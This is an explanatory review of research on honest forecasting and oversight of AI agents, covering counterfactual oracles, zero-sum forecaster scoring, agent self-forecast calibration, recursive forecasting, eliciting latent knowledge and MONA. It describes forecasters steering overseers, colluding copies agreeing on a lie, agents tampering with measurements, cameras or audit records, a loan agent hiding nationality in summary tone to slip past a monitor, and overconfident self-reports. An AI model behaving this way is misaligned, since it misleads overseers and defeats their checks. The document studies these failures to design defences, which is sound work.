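Another approach changes how the forecaster learns. If developers repeatedly train it on the latest results while ignoring how its forecasts influenced those results, each new forecast equals the probability that the previous one produced. In the project example, a forecast of 0.9 leads to 0.82, then 0.756, and the forecasts eventually settle at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such procedures lead to self-consistent forecasts, as do prediction markets in which each trader has little influence. LawZero's rule against training a predictor on the consequences of its answers has a similar purpose.

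Self-consistency does not guarantee a good result. In another of their examples, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run affects whether readers withdraw their money, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Retraining ends at 10% if it starts from a forecast below 60%, and at 90% if it starts from one above, so the chance of a run depends on where training happened to start.

A forecaster might also exploit its influence even if no one trained it to. Hudson says this could happen if a model searches for the report with the best expected score, if competition selects the forecasters with the best results, or if a model trained only on history generalises to exploiting its influence once its forecasts affect decisions.

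### Hiding some of the forecasts

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a "counterfactual oracle" to remove this influence. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes explain that the operators would hide a small, randomly chosen share of the answers until the events had happened, and train the oracle only on those answers. The oracle would learn to answer as though nobody would read its answers.

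Suppose the project has a 30% chance of failing if nobody sees a forecast. The oracle outputs 30% because no other answer would score better on a hidden question. If the operators publish that answer, the true probability of failure rises to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 34%. The forecast is then 4 percentage points too low, but the oracle did not choose it for its effect on the outcome.

Training this way is slow. If the operators hide 1% of answers, 1,000 requests yield ten training examples, and each may take months to resolve. A guardrail also has to decide the hidden cases without a forecast. If it allows those actions, some will do harm, but if it refuses them, the oracle learns nothing about what they would have done.

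Rubi and Johannes also describe how a hidden answer can leak. Operators who want to know the answer may ask again in different words, and the oracle's visible reply then influences the event it will be trained on. Other oracles cause a similar problem. Suppose two companies each have an oracle that forecasts semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as though its own forecast were hidden, but takes into account that people will read the other's. The only stable pairs of answers are again self-consistent forecasts, and if there are several, the oracles may settle on a harmful one.

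The operators could instead ask what would happen if no oracle existed. That would prevent the forecasts from influencing each other, but nobody knows how to train for it, because no real event could provide the correct answer. These forecasts would also be of little use for questions about a world full of AI systems.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson instead asks for a separate forecast for each action the overseer might take. If the forecast affects the world only through the overseer's choice of action, a forecast that assumes a particular action can't change its own outcome. But this brings back the first problem, because the forecaster can gain by steering the overseer towards a predictable action.

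To remove that incentive, Hudson has at least two forecasters compete. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero. Under an "optimistic" rule, the overseer takes the most favourable forecast for each action and then picks the action whose forecast is best.

In the example of plans A and B, two honest forecasters each end up with zero, whichever plan the overseer takes, so neither gains by steering the choice. The possible lies work out as follows:

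- If one forecaster reports 0.05 for plan A, the overseer still relies on the other's 0.6 and takes A. The liar's expected payment is −0.55², or about −0.30.
- If both report 0.05 for A, the overseer takes B and both receive zero. Either one could then switch to the truth, get A chosen and gain 0.30.
- If one reports 0.9 for plan B, the overseer takes B. The liar expects to lose 0.8² = 0.64 to an honest rival.

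Hudson proves that the overseer takes the best action, and all forecasts about that action are honest, in every equilibrium (a set of reports from which no forecaster can gain by changing only its own). This overcomes the impossibility result for a single forecaster without requiring the overseer to make random decisions. Hudson also proves that among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

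The proof doesn't guarantee honest forecasts about actions the overseer rejects, and those forecasts matter if they will be used to train an agent. An overseer who wants them to be honest too can randomise, but only among actions it would be willing to take if it knew the truth. Under Hudson's conditions, forecasts about all of these actions are honest in equilibrium and the overseer never has to take a catastrophic action, which is a large improvement on full support.

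The list of actions must be detailed enough that the forecast can't affect how an action is carried out. If "delete the logs" leaves open whether someone makes a copy first, a forecast about deletion may influence that choice and so change the outcome it predicts. Hudson shows that an overseer can search a long list by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 actions. But no list helps with the bank run, because the outcome depends on how thousands of readers react to the forecast.

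Hudson tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded forecasters for influencing the overseer. Without the zero-sum score, forecasts became more accurate for the chosen action, but their accuracy over all actions rose at first and then fell, and the overseer's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy rose and the overseer did better. In a second experiment, the zero-sum score removed manipulation that a model had already learned. The version that compared two different predictions from the same model removed it faster and more completely than simply removing the reward for manipulation did.

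The main proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Hudson lists relaxing this assumption as future work, though the experiments with differing predictions are encouraging. If forecasters make different mistakes, the optimistic rule tends to select the mistake that makes an action look safest, whereas the Bayesian harm bound uses the most pessimistic plausible theory. Hudson also offers a rule that averages the forecasts, but with more than two forecasters its guarantee needs further conditions, such as some randomness in the decision or forecasters who can coordinate.

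Competition also cannot expose an error that all the forecasters share. If none of them knows that a backup is broken, they all report the same low risk and receive zero. They also receive zero if they all agree to tell the same lie, just as they would if they all told the truth, so a small outside benefit from getting the deletion approved could make lying worthwhile. The equilibrium proof relies on the fact that one of them could score higher by abandoning the lie, but two copies of the same model may not behave like rivals.

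## Asking the agent to predict the effects of its own actions

An agent that asks to delete old logs may have already spent an hour on the server and learned things about the deletion's effects that no outside forecaster knows. Asking the agent for a forecast takes little more than an extra prompt.

An overseer who relies on the agent's own forecasts faces three obstacles. The agent may not know what its action will do. It may know but have no reason to give the overseer its best forecast. And because it also carries out the action, it may be able to make its forecast come true.

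### How well agents predict their own success

Most measurements of how well models predict their own results concern success at a task. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, found that models could learn to predict which questions they would answer correctly, but that their predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

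In a second experiment, the researchers offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them. The models' decisions were consistent with their stated probabilities of success, which suggests that they acted on these forecasts. The probabilities were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts. Some, notably the Claude Sonnet models, declined more contracts after failing and earned more, but they became only slightly better at telling which contracts they could complete.

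Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to large code repositories. One copy of a model wrote the code, and another estimated the chance that it would pass, either before the attempt or after seeing the result. In a third version, the second copy had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

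The last three columns of the table give the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | True success rate | Average forecast after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after a bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
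| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished code did not improve the forecasts and may have made them worse, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one case, a plausible one-line addition failed after a reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-searching reviewer had given it 25%, having noticed that a later function would drop the new field.

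An overseer with past results can correct for overconfidence. When Kaddour and colleagues adjusted GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts to match observed success rates, the average gap between the two fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But this kind of adjustment doesn't improve the AUROC, so the corrected forecasts still don't help much in choosing which changes to reject. Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. Before the attempt, all three models predicted the same result for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

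In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three newer models to forecast their success on command-line tasks from the task description alone. GLM-5.2, the strongest, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on another. Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a consumer device, overestimated its success rate by 38 and 41 points. On one task it forecast an 88% chance of success and then failed all 32 attempts.

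GLM-5.2's Brier score on the first benchmark was 0.21. Since 72.8% of its attempts there succeeded, forecasting 72.8% for every task would have scored about 0.20. The best self-forecasts in this comparison were therefore slightly less accurate than a constant forecast based on past results.

### Whether forecasts improve during the task

If the agent's advantage is what it learns while working, its forecasts should improve as the task goes on. Barkan and colleagues tested this with ten models on 499 software repairs, asking for a new forecast after each tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better in their forecasts after submission than in those at the first step. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through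 to 17% at three quarters, but the drop was similar whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five models research difficult questions on the web and state their confidence at each step. They found that confidence became informative only at the end. Its average AUROC was no more than 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 when the work was 90% done, but it was 0.85 at completion.

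They attribute this to agents changing direction. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one detectable change of direction, with an average of 8.5 per run. An agent's confidence in a line of search carries little information about the final answer if it later abandons that line.

Li and colleagues recommend using the agent's final confidence to decide whether to start again. That suits web research, where a failed attempt wastes only time and computing. It would not help with the log request, because the agent would have deleted the logs by the time its confidence became informative.

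Some of the uncertainty is unavoidable, because attempts at the same task start out alike and the events that will separate success from failure have not happened yet. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) compared repeated attempts at the same simulated household task. At the first step, the stated confidence of two untrained agents had AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.40, where 0.5 is chance. Over all steps, both agents reached about 0.65, but a rule that gave later steps lower confidence did better (0.75 and 0.68).

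Agents' poor self-knowledge has one benefit for the overseer. An agent that wanted to evade oversight would need to judge whether an attempt would succeed, and Barkan and colleagues argue that current models' overconfidence limits the risk of evasion. Training agents to forecast their own success more accurately would also make them better at choosing when to attempt it.

### Side effects are harder to assess

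An accurate forecast of success can omit the harm. In the log request, the agent could correctly predict a 99% chance of freeing the disk space without mentioning the audit.

Agents have some ability to predict the immediate effects of their actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) examined the predictions in a model's reasoning about how a command-line environment would respond. The model was right in 69.9% of the turns that contained a prediction, and in 78.3% after it was trained as a simulator. In one task, the trained model predicted that changing a mail server's routing table would not be enough, because the server rejects unknown recipients before it checks the table, so the model looked for a different fix.

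Unauthorised side effects are common even when agents finish their tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent did something unauthorised, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% for tasks with ambiguous instructions. Among models with similar success rates, the rate of such effects differed by a factor of up to 4.7, so predicting whether an agent will succeed is a poor way to predict its side effects.

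Models also have trouble recognising side effects in a finished record. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), GPT-5.5 correctly labelled 77.7% of critical mistakes but only 24.1% of bad side effects, and Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 75.8% and 12.1%. An answer counted as correct only if it used the exact label, so a model may have noticed the problem but classified it as another kind of mistake. Neither study asked agents to forecast side effects. An overseer most needs to know how well agents can do this, and the success figures are a weak guide to it.

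### Why a capable agent may withhold its best forecast

Even if the agent could foresee the failed audit, it might leave it out of its forecast, because its training may not have given it a reason to include it. Developers usually reward a model soon after it answers. They can check a one-week forecast against events, but if they have to reward a three-month forecast today, they can only judge how good it looks. Training then favours persuasive long-term forecasts, whether or not they are accurate.

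*Recursive forecasting*, Arun's 2026 post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, illustrates this with an imaginary model called Requiem. Its forecasts for the coming month are excellent. When users ask in August about an election in November, it gives a polished and thorough answer, but events soon contradict it, even on points that Requiem normally gets right. During training, the developers had checked its short-term forecasts against events, while a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) had graded the long-term ones immediately.

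Arun's remedy is to replace one long forecast with a chain of short ones:

1. On August 7, the developers ask the model what it will predict on September 7 about its own October 7 forecast.
2. On September 7, they ask what it will forecast on October 7 about the election. They reward the August answer according to how close it was to this one.
3. On October 7, they ask who will win, and use the answer to reward the September one.
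4. On November 7, they use the election result to reward the October answer.

Suppose the model gives a candidate a 55% chance in August, 60% in September and 70% in October, and the candidate wins. The squared penalty is 0.05² = 0.0025 for the August answer, 0.1² = 0.01 for the September answer and 0.3² = 0.09 for the October answer. The model receives each reward about a month after answering, but only the last one depends directly on the election.

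The method relies on the fact that, under a squared penalty, the best answer is the average of whatever the developers will compare it with. In October, that average is the candidate's chance of winning, given the evidence so far. In September, it is the average of the possible October answers, so if the model expects its forecast to be higher in October, it should already raise it in September. The same reasoning applies in August, so each answer should be the model's honest forecast of the election.

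### The link to temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning is a family of training methods that also uses later estimates to correct earlier ones. Its update rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where V(s) is the present estimate, V(s′) the next one, r any reward received in between, γ a discount on the future and α the size of the adjustment. In the election example, r is 0 and γ is 1. If α is 0.1, the August estimate moves a tenth of the way from 55% to 60%, which gives 55.5%.

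Temporal-difference learning uses these corrections to teach a model to forecast. Arun's proposal assumes that the model can already forecast, and aims to give it a reason to do so. The developers explain the scoring to the model, and Arun hopes this would work fairly well even before any training. The post reports no experiment, so the case for the proposal is theoretical.

### Limits and accumulating bias

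The proposal is meant for a model that cares about reward within a short time, and it would not help with a model that has some other motive, such as pleasing the user. The model must also believe that the developers will score it as promised. If it suspects a test, it may go back to giving answers that look good.

Developers must control the rewards until the last step. A model asked whether AI systems will seize power might expect those systems to control the final reward, and so give whatever answer it thinks they would reward. Arun suggests using the method mainly for events whose outcomes will be known well before any such takeover, or for measurable warning signs. The post also warns against training another system to score well on these forecasts.

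Self-fulfilling forecasts are a problem for outside forecasters too, but Arun notes that they may be much harder to handle if the model acts in the world between forecasts. This seriously limits an overseer who wants to question an agent while it works.

Errors can also accumulate along the chain. A gap in the model's knowledge affects the final forecast once, however long the chain is. A preference for optimistic answers can enter at every step. Suppose the model chooses its answer p to maximise

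−(p − m)² + bp,

where m is the average answer it expects at the next step and b measures its preference for a higher number. The best choice is p = m + b/2. If b is 0.04, the October answer is two percentage points too high, the September answer four and the August answer six. The bias grows in proportion to the number of steps.

Arun notes that under the logarithmic score, the bias grows exponentially. Suppose the model is biased toward reporting a low risk of harm, with b equal to −0.1. After ten steps, it would report a true risk of 1% as about 0.4%.

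Arun expects training to correct this, because each biased answer differs from the next one and loses reward. But the correction may be slow. If news typically moves forecasts by ten points a month, the developers would need about 100 questions to tell a steady two-point bias from chance.

### When the final measurement may be false

Recursive forecasting depends on the final measurement being correct. If the agent can alter the status page that the developers use to check whether the logs exist, the chain will reward accurate forecasts of the altered page.

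*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, addresses this problem using a hypothetical AI system, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and another part of the system picks the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false image. To predict that image correctly, the predictor must in some form represent the tampering. The aim is to get the predictor to report this "latent knowledge", information it uses that does not appear on screen.

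The obvious method is to train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the correct answers in simple cases where they are sure what happened. Two very different reporters could pass this training:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's own information into an answer. It would report that the diamond is gone.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. It would report that the diamond is safe.

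Both give the same answers in the simple cases, so the training data cannot distinguish them. If the people who label the data make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on extra cameras, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool them all. They also consider richer training data and training penalties meant to favour honest reporters, and conclude that none of these solves the problem. They reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so they show that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would.

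An overseer questioning an agent about the logs faces the same uncertainty. If the agent answers correctly about small deletions that engineers can check, it may be reporting honestly or telling the engineers what they would conclude for themselves.

### Paying an agent that chooses the action

Even when the measurements are sound, an agent rewarded for accurate forecasts can control the outcomes it forecasts. It could predict that a software update will fail, make sure that it does, and receive a perfect Brier score. This matters for designs such as *WMLLM* (2026), in which a model must predict the consequences of its proposed solution before acting, and its reward depends partly on the prediction error.

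Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, ask how to pay an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result, when the overseer always follows the recommendation. One of the simplest rules that works, leaving out a constant, pays

my − m²/2,

where m is the value the expert predicts and y is the value the overseer actually obtains. If the true expected value is μ, the expert's average payment is mμ − m²/2. This is highest when m = μ, where it equals μ²/2. For positive values, that amount rises with μ, so the expert does best to recommend the most valuable action and predict its value honestly.

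In the earlier example, plans A and B succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1. If success is worth 1, an expert who recommends A and reports 0.6 earns 0.18 on average. Recommending B and reporting 0.1 earns 0.005, and recommending A while claiming 0.9 earns 0.135. Under the Brier penalty alone, the expert would choose B, because its outcome is easier to predict than A's.

Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret such payments as selling the expert shares in the overseer's project. Each share pays y, and the price rises with every share bought. The expert buys until the price reaches what it thinks a share is worth, so its purchases reveal its expected value for y. An expert that also carries out the plan has a reason to do it well, because its shares pay more if the project goes better.

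They prove that payments must depend on the realised value in this way. Suppose two actions are equally valuable but the expert earns more from recommending the first. If the second became slightly more valuable, the expert would still recommend the first. The expected payment for an honest report can therefore depend only on the action's expected value. Any extra reward for predicting other details would lead the expert to favour actions whose details are easy to predict.

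This limits what an overseer can learn. An expected loss of $2,000 could mean a 4% chance of losing $50,000 or a 0.02% chance of losing $10 million. The expert has no strict incentive to reveal which, unless the two differ under the overseer's measure of value. The overseer could count only catastrophes, so that the expected value is the chance of avoiding one. But the expert would then recommend the safest action, even if it accomplishes nothing.

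For a task that either succeeds or fails, twice the payment above equals y − (m − y)², which is one point for success minus the Brier penalty. An agent's reward can therefore include a Brier penalty without distorting its choices, as long as the penalty carries no more weight than success. If the penalty has three times the weight, a plan with a 10% chance of success earns 0.1 − 3 × 0.09 = −0.17 on average, while a plan that is certain to fail earns 0, so the agent gains by making sure the plan fails. When a task has more than two possible results, rewarding accuracy about the details can distort the choice at any weight.

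The overseer can still use private information. If only the overseer knows whether the backup is sound, it can ask the agent for a recommendation for each case, such as "delete if it is sound, otherwise compress". It can also reward the agent for an honest forecast of the backup's condition, because the recommendation doesn't affect that condition.

Oesterheld and Conitzer find that when there are several experts, in general none of them can be allowed to profit from the project's failure. This rules out an obvious way to get a second agent to criticise a plan, which is to reward it when the plan goes wrong.

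All of these payments depend on the value the overseer measures. In the log request, the overseer measures it in the audit three months later, so an agent with shares in the result would gain from falsifying the records. The overseer adopted forecasts to avoid relying on observed results, but these payments make it rely on them again.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a way for the overseer to score a recommendation without carrying it out. Suppose that, whether or not the old logs are deleted, the overseer will learn if the auditors asked for them. Deleting the logs gains $500 if the auditors don't ask and loses $49,500 if they do. The overseer can then score a recommendation to delete the logs even if it refused the request. The score still arrives late, and it works only if the agent's advice cannot change what the overseer learns. That condition might fail if the agent can email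 the auditors.

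## Training an agent on predicted instead of observed results

Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to reward, can give an agent an incentive to alter the measurements its reward depends on. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method that removes part of this incentive. The method trains the agent on one step at a time, and each step's reward includes the overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later.

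MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training is myopic, or short-sighted, because it ignores later rewards. The overseer considers an action's future consequences when rating it. The idea goes back to Arthur, an agent imagined by Christiano, who takes the action he expects his human overseer, Hugh, to rate highest.

### The two objectives

Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Sometimes one action is enough, as when a chatbot pleases a user by agreeing with a mistake. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that earn the reward together but not separately. MONA is meant to prevent only multi-step hacks.

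Suppose developers reward a server agent for freeing disk space, penalize it for any alert about missing files, and deduct 0.05 for each change to the settings. The agent could turn off the alerts and then delete the logs, which earns −0.05 and then 1. Or it could list the largest files and then compress the logs, which earns 0 and then 0.6.

In each state s, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a that maximises

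r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at the next two steps, and γ is a discount on the future. With γ = 1, turning off the alerts is worth 0.95 and listing the files is worth 0.6, so the agent learns to turn off the alerts.

MONA leaves out the later rewards and maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. If the overseer sees no use in turning off the alerts and some use in listing the files, it might give them approval of 0 and 0.2. The totals are then −0.05 and 0.2, and training strengthens the harmless step. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the start of a hack. It only has to see less use in that step than in the alternative.

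Grading each step does not have this effect by itself. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told the podcast host Filan (2025) that developers who reward individual steps today usually still train the agent to maximise the sum of those rewards. The agent can then still learn to take an early step because it raises the rewards for later ones.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

The main theorem uses a diagram in which arrows run from the agent's decision to everything it affects. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could get more reward by controlling that variable directly. It has this incentive when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to a reward that counts in training for that decision.

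Let aᵢ be the action at step i, sᵢ the state that follows it and T the last step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when choosing aᵢ:

- an ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state from sᵢ to s_T and every reward from rᵢ to r_T;
- a MONA agent has one on sᵢ and on the immediate and approval rewards for step i, but not on any later state or reward.

The proof follows the action's effects along the arrows, from the next state to the one after it, and so on to the end. In ordinary training, each of these states leads to a reward that counts towards the training of aᵢ. In MONA, later rewards don't count, so no path through a later state ends in a reward that counts. When the server agent decides whether to turn off the alerts, it therefore gains nothing from what they would have shown at the next step.

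The agent does have an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by giving the overseer a persuasive but false reason to turn off the alerts. The theorem also describes only what training encourages. If developers have given a model a "character" by other means, the model may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never rewarded.

### Where approval can come from

An overseer can base approval on a hand-written formula, human scores, a model trained on human ratings, or an AI that judges steps against written principles. Training can wait longer for a forecast than a live decision can, so the overseer can also run a prediction market or a tournament, or commission a long research project. The agent may explain its action before the overseer judges it, but this gives the agent more opportunity to mislead the overseer within a single step.

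Approval must not depend on the actual result of the agent's action. If it did, the agent would earn high approval for turning off the alerts whenever the deletion went unnoticed.

Farquhar and colleagues rank several options between pure judgment and the actual result, roughly by safety. In the safest, overseers ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves, but this rules out any plan they could not carry out. The team expects it will often be better for overseers to judge how useful the action would be if the agent carried on, without seeing what the agent does next. Markets and research teams come next, followed by simulated outcomes. At the far end, the overseer plays out the whole task in the real environment and rewards the result, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

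Markets rank below the overseer's own judgment because traders may foresee a hack and price it in. If they bet on the server agent's final reward and realise that turning off the alerts will raise it, they will bid up the forecast for that step. The overseer would then reward the step without knowing why the price rose. Having traders bet on the audit's result instead would avoid this problem, provided the agent cannot also tamper with the audit.

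### Three experiments

In each experiment, the researchers compared MONA with ordinary training. In the two experiments that used language models, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier steps. The agent in both of these experiments was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, and each task had two steps.

The first experiment, test-driven development, imitates a task in which the overseer relies on the agent for part of the evaluation. The agent read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model graded the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was the share of the agent's tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

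Ordinary training taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then write code that passed them without solving the problem. This agent earned a higher measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on a separate set of thorough tests. Both agents tried this hack during training, but only the one trained the ordinary way learned it.

Filan asked why the MONA agent did not write trivial tests, since grading based only on correctness would give them full marks. Lindner replied that the grader probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, despite its instructions, and that the team had not run a version that rewarded only correctness. Even with such a grader, he said, MONA would create no pressure towards trivial tests. The result therefore depended partly on an overseer with a vague preference for good work. That is a reasonable model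 of a human overseer, but the theorem does not guarantee such a preference.

In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality, Welsh or English, always predicted the correct answer, and a comparison of income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at nationality. The agent scored 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

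The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, which it could do only by using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

The ordinary agent had hidden the information in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned that an English teacher with the same figures had an extremely low margin. The penalties were close to zero for both agents, so the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden signals, but not that the monitor's penalty caused them.

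The loan task was easy for a short-sighted agent. Each application contained only a few facts and the summary had no length limit, so the agent could pass on everything relevant even though training never rewarded it for that. Lindner expected the agent to perform somewhat worse if the applications were long and the summaries had to be short.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, allowed much longer hacks. On a four-by-four grid, the agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earned 1 for each box that went in and lost 0.01 for each step that didn't put a box in. A camera monitored the hole, and the attempt ended when it detected a box falling in. If the agent first blocked the camera's view with a box, it could get both boxes into the hole and roughly double its reward.

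The researchers simulated an overseer by training a separate policy that pushed in only one box. The approval for each action was the reward that this policy could expect afterwards. Blocking the camera earned no extra approval, because it did not help a policy that would stop at one box.

The MONA agent, trained one step at a time, pushed in a single box as intended. When the researchers trained it to account for more future steps, it began to block the camera, starting with the positions from which this hack took the fewest steps.

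An agent may avoid a hack only because it never tried it. To rule this out, the researchers also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera. This agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task, so MONA had changed what training rewarded as well as what the agent tried.

### Errors in the overseer's foresight

In Camera Dropbox, the simulated overseer's approval exactly matched how useful each action was. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval to imitate a less accurate overseer. The agent then needed a longer horizon to make up for the errors and learn the task, but even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the task and too short for the hack. Lindner told Filan that this range might run from about 5 to 15 steps. It narrows as approval gets worse, because the task requires a longer horizon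 while the length of the hack stays the same.

The agent hacked less without approval than with very noisy approval, although it again needed a longer horizon to learn the task. This supports the idea behind the design, that safety comes from short-sighted training and competence from approval.

Random errors are easier to handle because they favour good and bad steps equally often. An overseer with a systematic bias, such as always seeing fewer alerts as an improvement, would approve of turning alerts off every time. Lindner agreed that systematic errors are potentially more serious and called it an open question whether they would reward preparations for a hack. He expected they usually would not, partly because he hoped people could correct a bias once someone pointed it out.

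### A forecast that brought the hack back

In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen model, one that training no longer changed, and let it decide on the loan. They used the score for that decision as the approval for the summary.

The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. Nobody had trained the frozen model to look for a signal, but it accepted applicants whose summaries sounded favourable and rejected the others, as many human readers would. The agent could therefore still steer the frozen model, even though it could no longer coordinate with its own future self.

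Training was as short-sighted as before, so the problem came from the approval, which depended on what happened after the summary. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer. A more accurate forecast can be worse for this purpose, because if the measured reward can be hacked, approval based on a perfect forecast of it will reward the hack.

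### Approval learned from examples

An overseer cannot calculate perfect approval for real tasks, and would often have to train a model to supply approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this with two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it would lead to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

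| Training | Attempts that hacked | Attempts that did the intended task | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from data the original team released, so they confirm its published result but do not replicate it independently. The third row is new.

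The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it also rarely did anything useful. An attempt can last up to 50 steps, so 1,536 steps of training amount to only about 31 full-length attempts. An agent with so little practice may be unable to block a camera and push in two boxes even if its training rewards that. Heath acknowledges that longer training might lead to better performance or to hacking, and that most of the results come from a single run. The low score and the absence of hacking are therefore weak evidence about how well learned approval can work and how safe it is.

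The classifiers also learned to recognise hacks from labelled examples. Many overseers would not have such examples, because MONA is meant for hacks that the overseer cannot detect.

### Good strategies the overseer cannot foresee

Like Christiano's Arthur, a MONA agent passes over good strategies whose value the overseer does not see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for a MONA agent to learn a move like move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

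The agent can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for an action is the future reward that an expert could expect after it:

r_A(s, a) = E[v(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and v(s′) is the expert's expected reward from there. The agent then picks the best step on the assumption that the expert will take over, and does the same again at the next step. The team proves that its expected reward is at least as high as the expert's from every state. An agent that perfectly imitated the expert would only equal it.

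If v comes from the best possible policy instead, MONA also finds a policy that is optimal for the measured reward. So if hacking earns the most reward, training on perfect forecasts of that reward teaches the agent to hack.

Filan thought move 37 was a less damaging example than it seems. Lee and the commentators did not dismiss the move once they saw it, and people can understand many surprising openings by looking about ten moves ahead. Lindner suggested that a team of experts debating the move might have approved it. He often recognises good research proposals that he would not have thought of, so he expects that human approval could train an agent to do research much better than he can. Filan proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to measure how far it could surpass the amateur.

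### Hacking the forecast itself

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that short-sighted training does not remove the problem, because an overseer who imagines the future can be deceived about it. In his example, as Filan retells it, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book that will be pro-AI propaganda. The overseer does not realise this, imagines the finished book selling well, and approves, which rewards the first step of a long and harmful plan.

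Lindner conceded that such a plan could score best under MONA but argued that training is unlikely to find it. An early step earns no reward for making a later hack possible, so training strengthens the step only if it looks good to the overseer for some other reason.

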